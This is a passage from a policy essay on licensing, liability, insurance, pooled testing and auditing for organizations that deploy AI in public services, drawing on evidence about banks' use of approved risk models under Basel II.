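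Regulators should also decide in advance what happens when an error appears. In *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector*, Xavier (2026) proposes, but does not test, "if-then" rules for public bodies, under which a given pattern of incidents triggers independent review, closer human oversight or suspension. Officials would then set the limit before they have a budget and a reputation invested in the system. If the agreed limit is 1 percent, one serious error in 500 cases need not end a trial, because the highest plausible error rate would be about 0.9 percent.

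Staged permission works best for frequent decisions whose mistakes soon become visible. A doctor can review a prescription in minutes, but a model's prediction of which children will suffer abuse over the next five years can take that long to check, so 500 such cases initially give a regulator far less evidence than 500 prescriptions.

### What banks did after approval

Banking has tested licensing for years. Banks must fund part of their lending with their own capital, so that shareholders absorb losses before depositors do. Under the standard rules, a bank with €100 million in ordinary business loans needs about €8 million of capital. Since an international agreement called Basel II took effect in the late 2000s, large banks have been able to use their own models of loan risk if supervisors approve them. If an approved model rates the loans half as risky, the bank needs only about €4 million.

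Supervisors examine a bank's data, staff and methods before they approve its models, so they assess the bank as well as the models. But a bank gains from a model that makes its loans look safe, because it can then hold less capital. Banks with little capital to spare gain the most, because raising more is expensive for them.

In *The Manipulation of Basel Risk-Weights*, Mike Mariathasan and Ouarda Merrouche (2014) studied 115 banks in 21 mostly rich countries, all of which eventually received approval to use their own risk models. After approval, the banks' reported risk fell as a share of their total assets. It fell more at weakly capitalized banks, in countries where the legal framework for supervision was weak, and where supervisors had many banks with approved models to oversee. Mariathasan and Merrouche checked whether better measurement could explain the pattern and concluded that some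 of the decline was strategic.

*The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (2016), by Markus Behn, Rainer Haselmann and Vikrant Vig, gives more detailed evidence from German loan records. German banks switched to their own models one group of loans at a time, so the study could compare loans under the old and new rules within the same bank. The approved models predicted default rates 0.5 to 1 percentage point too low. Yet the banks charged higher interest on these loans, which suggests that they knew the loans were riskier than the models predicted. Banks with more to gain from understating risk understated it more.

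These results support part of the worry that the organizations most eager to automate are the least able to do it safely. The weakest banks had the strongest reason to misuse their permission, even though all of them had passed the supervisors' test. But their weakness was financial, and a bank needs skilled staff to build a model that understates risk and still wins approval. A license can show that an organization is able to use a system well, but it doesn't change the organization's incentives.

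International regulators responded in 2017 by agreeing on a floor. Once countries have fully phased it in, a bank's models can't reduce its total measured risk below 72.5 percent of what the standard method gives. If the €100 million in loans were the bank's whole business, it would need at least €5.8 million of capital, regardless of its model's results. For a similar check on AI, regulators could have independent experts decide a random sample of a deployer's cases again, then compare the error rate they find with the one the deployer reports.

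The comparison could be harder to make for a benefit agency than for a bank. A bank eventually finds out which borrowers failed to repay, but an agency that wrongly rejects an applicant may never learn of the mistake. Its supervisor therefore has to pay someone to look for such mistakes.

### Liability and insurance

Making deployers pay for harm gives them a direct incentive to reduce it. The system described earlier saves its deployer 10 per case and causes 25 of harm, but spending 5 on testing reduces the harm to 4. Testing prevents 21 of harm, so it pays for itself once the deployer bears more than 5/21 of the harm, or about 24 percent. Liability can therefore change the deployer's decision even if courts don't fully compensate every victim.

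Liability works only if someone notices the harm and can prove it. People rejected by a system often don't know why, and they may have lost too little money to interest a lawyer. Fines and damages also may not change a public agency's conduct if the money comes from the general budget rather than from the officials who chose the system.

Liability also works badly for the poorest organizations, a problem Steven Shavell described in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). A company with $1 million in assets that causes $10 million of harm can pay for at most 10 percent of it. In the example above, such a company would skip the test however strict the law was.

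European law will soon place more liability on vendors. Under a 2024 directive, companies that make defective software, including AI, will be liable for deaths, injuries and property damage if the product comes onto the market after December 9, 2026. But the directive doesn't cover purely financial losses, such as a benefit that an agency wrongly refused, and the European Commission withdrew a separate proposal that would have made it easier to sue over other harm from AI.

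Compulsory insurance could deal with organizations that can't pay for the harm they cause. In the invented example of 200 organizations, 5 percent of adoptions by more able organizations lead to serious harm, compared with 30 percent of those by less able ones. If each case costs $1 million, a fair premium would be $50,000 for the first group and $300,000 for the second. An insurer would have a reason to find out which group a customer belongs to, perhaps by offering a discount for a good local test. A high premium would also be a warning to an organization that has overestimated its ability.

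An insurer that can't tell the groups apart would have to charge everyone $150,000, the average for all adopters. More able organizations would then pay three times their fair price, and if insurance were voluntary, many would go without it. Insurers also base prices on past claims, and undiscovered harm leads to no claims, so an agency that never looked for wrongful rejections might get a cheap policy.

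### Buying and testing together

Agencies can also share expertise that they lack individually. Suppose ten agencies that are poor judges of AI systems consider the same bad system. In the earlier model, each has a 31 percent chance of adopting it, so on average about three do. If they let one good judge choose for them all, the chance of adopting it falls to 2 percent. But when the good judge is wrong, all ten agencies adopt the system, which would almost never happen if they chose separately.

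Pooled purchasing therefore reduces the number of failures but makes the remaining ones larger. It also makes mistakes easier to correct, as long as members tell each other about them. A group of states that shared test results could have warned all its members as soon as one found the diabetes error. It would also have more power than a small city to demand the right to test a vendor's product.

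Even large governments don't always share what they learn. American federal agencies more than doubled their use of AI between 2023 and 2024. *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), a report by Congress's auditor, the GAO, calls on agencies to collect lessons from past AI purchases and apply them to later ones.

A shared testing service would go further by checking the system on each member's own records. This could help small hospitals, which test their models less than large ones do. If designing a test for a sepsis model cost $200,000 and running it at each hospital cost $10,000, a hospital working alone would pay $210,000. If twenty hospitals split the design cost, each would pay $20,000 in total. Every hospital would still need someone to act on the results and watch for later changes.

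*Open Veins of AI Auditing* (Galdon Clavell and Magaard, 2026) argues that AI auditing services are missing because nobody pays for them, and that skills follow once someone does. The paper found fewer than 20 published independent audits and assessments of AI systems in Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean, South Asia and Southeast Asia over ten years, though Latin American governments alone are known to have at least 234 algorithms. Galdon Clavell and Magaard's organization, Eticas, carried out 13 small assessments in Africa and the Asia-Pacific region, and in every system it found problems that developers could act on. Each assessment made the next one cheaper because Eticas could reuse its templates.

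Eticas is paid to do audits, so it has an interest in more of them. It found a problem in every system it assessed, but that doesn't show that fixing the problems improved anyone's life. Still, the assessments show that a small team can examine a system in a poor country without a large budget.

Galdon Clavell and Magaard want development banks and charities to make independent, published evaluations a condition of their grants. They describe an audit of a government system in Latin America that scored 3.9 million children for risk of harm. The audit found that the system largely detected poverty, but the report was never released. Evidence from medicine suggests that publication matters. Among large, publicly funded heart trials, 57 percent reported a positive result before researchers had to register their trials in advance, and 8 percent did afterwards.

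A badly designed audit rule can achieve little. New York City requires employers that use certain hiring algorithms to publish a yearly bias audit. Fewer than 5 percent of the employers covered did so, according to Galdon Clavell and Magaard, and those that did reported acceptable results. The required audit compares average outcomes, so a system can pass while treating some applicants badly at one stage of hiring. Employers with poor results may also have decided not to publish them.

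### The case against gatekeeping

Strict tests could keep AI away from the places where people make the worst decisions. A poor district may have slow, inaccurate caseworkers and fail a readiness test for the same reason, a lack of money. If only rich institutions can get permission to use AI, their decisions will improve and the gap between them and poor institutions will widen. There is some evidence for this in banking, where Behn and colleagues found that the option to use their own models helped large banks at the expense of smaller banks.

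Delaying a better system also harms people. Suppose an agency decides 100,000 cases a year and gets 25 percent wrong, and a new system would reduce that to 15 percent. If licensing takes two years, the agency makes 20,000 wrong decisions that the system would have prevented. Nobody is likely to hold an inquiry into those errors, so regulators may give them too little weight.

A test will also turn away organizations that would have done no serious harm. In the example of 200 organizations, 60 more able and 40 less able ones adopt, and 15 adoptions cause serious harm. Suppose a licensing test passes 90 percent of the more able adopters and 30 percent of the less able ones. Harmful adoptions fall from 15 to about 6, but the test blocks 34 organizations, about 25 of which would have caused no serious harm. The test may be worthwhile if it prevents harm like Robodebt, but it may not be if the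 blocked systems would have saved lives.

Regulators can limit what a system does without banning it. A weak agency could use AI to flag cases or draft letters without a license, and apply for one only when it wanted the system to decide alone. It would still get some of the benefit, and it could use the early cases as evidence in its application. This works only if staff have time to review what the system flags. If they don't, the system is in effect making the decisions, so the regulator would have to check how often staff disagree with it.

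Regulators should also compare an AI system's decisions with the ones it would replace. Measuring the current error rate is expensive for a poor agency, which is a reason for the government or a shared testing service to pay for it.

If poor institutions get AI without support, they may gain less than the objection implies. At Penda Health's Kenyan clinics, diagnosis and treatment clearly improved only after the first month, as the company coached its staff and refined the tool. Galdon Clavell and Magaard similarly argue that a landslide warning saves lives only if officials can get it to the village and help people leave. Funding for training and monitoring may therefore narrow the gap more than easy access to software would.

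All of this costs money, and a legislature can easily require a readiness test without funding the help. The test alone would then do much of what critics fear. The law could guard against this by requiring the government to offer a testing service before it can refuse anyone a license, and by letting low-autonomy uses go ahead if the regulator doesn't answer within a fixed time.

Regulators can also lack capacity, or approve the wrong thing. Arkansas needed federal approval for how it set home-care hours, and a federal official told the state it could not go back to leaving those hours to nurses' discretion. A license to automate should therefore include prior approval of a plan for returning decisions to people, with enough trained staff to make them.
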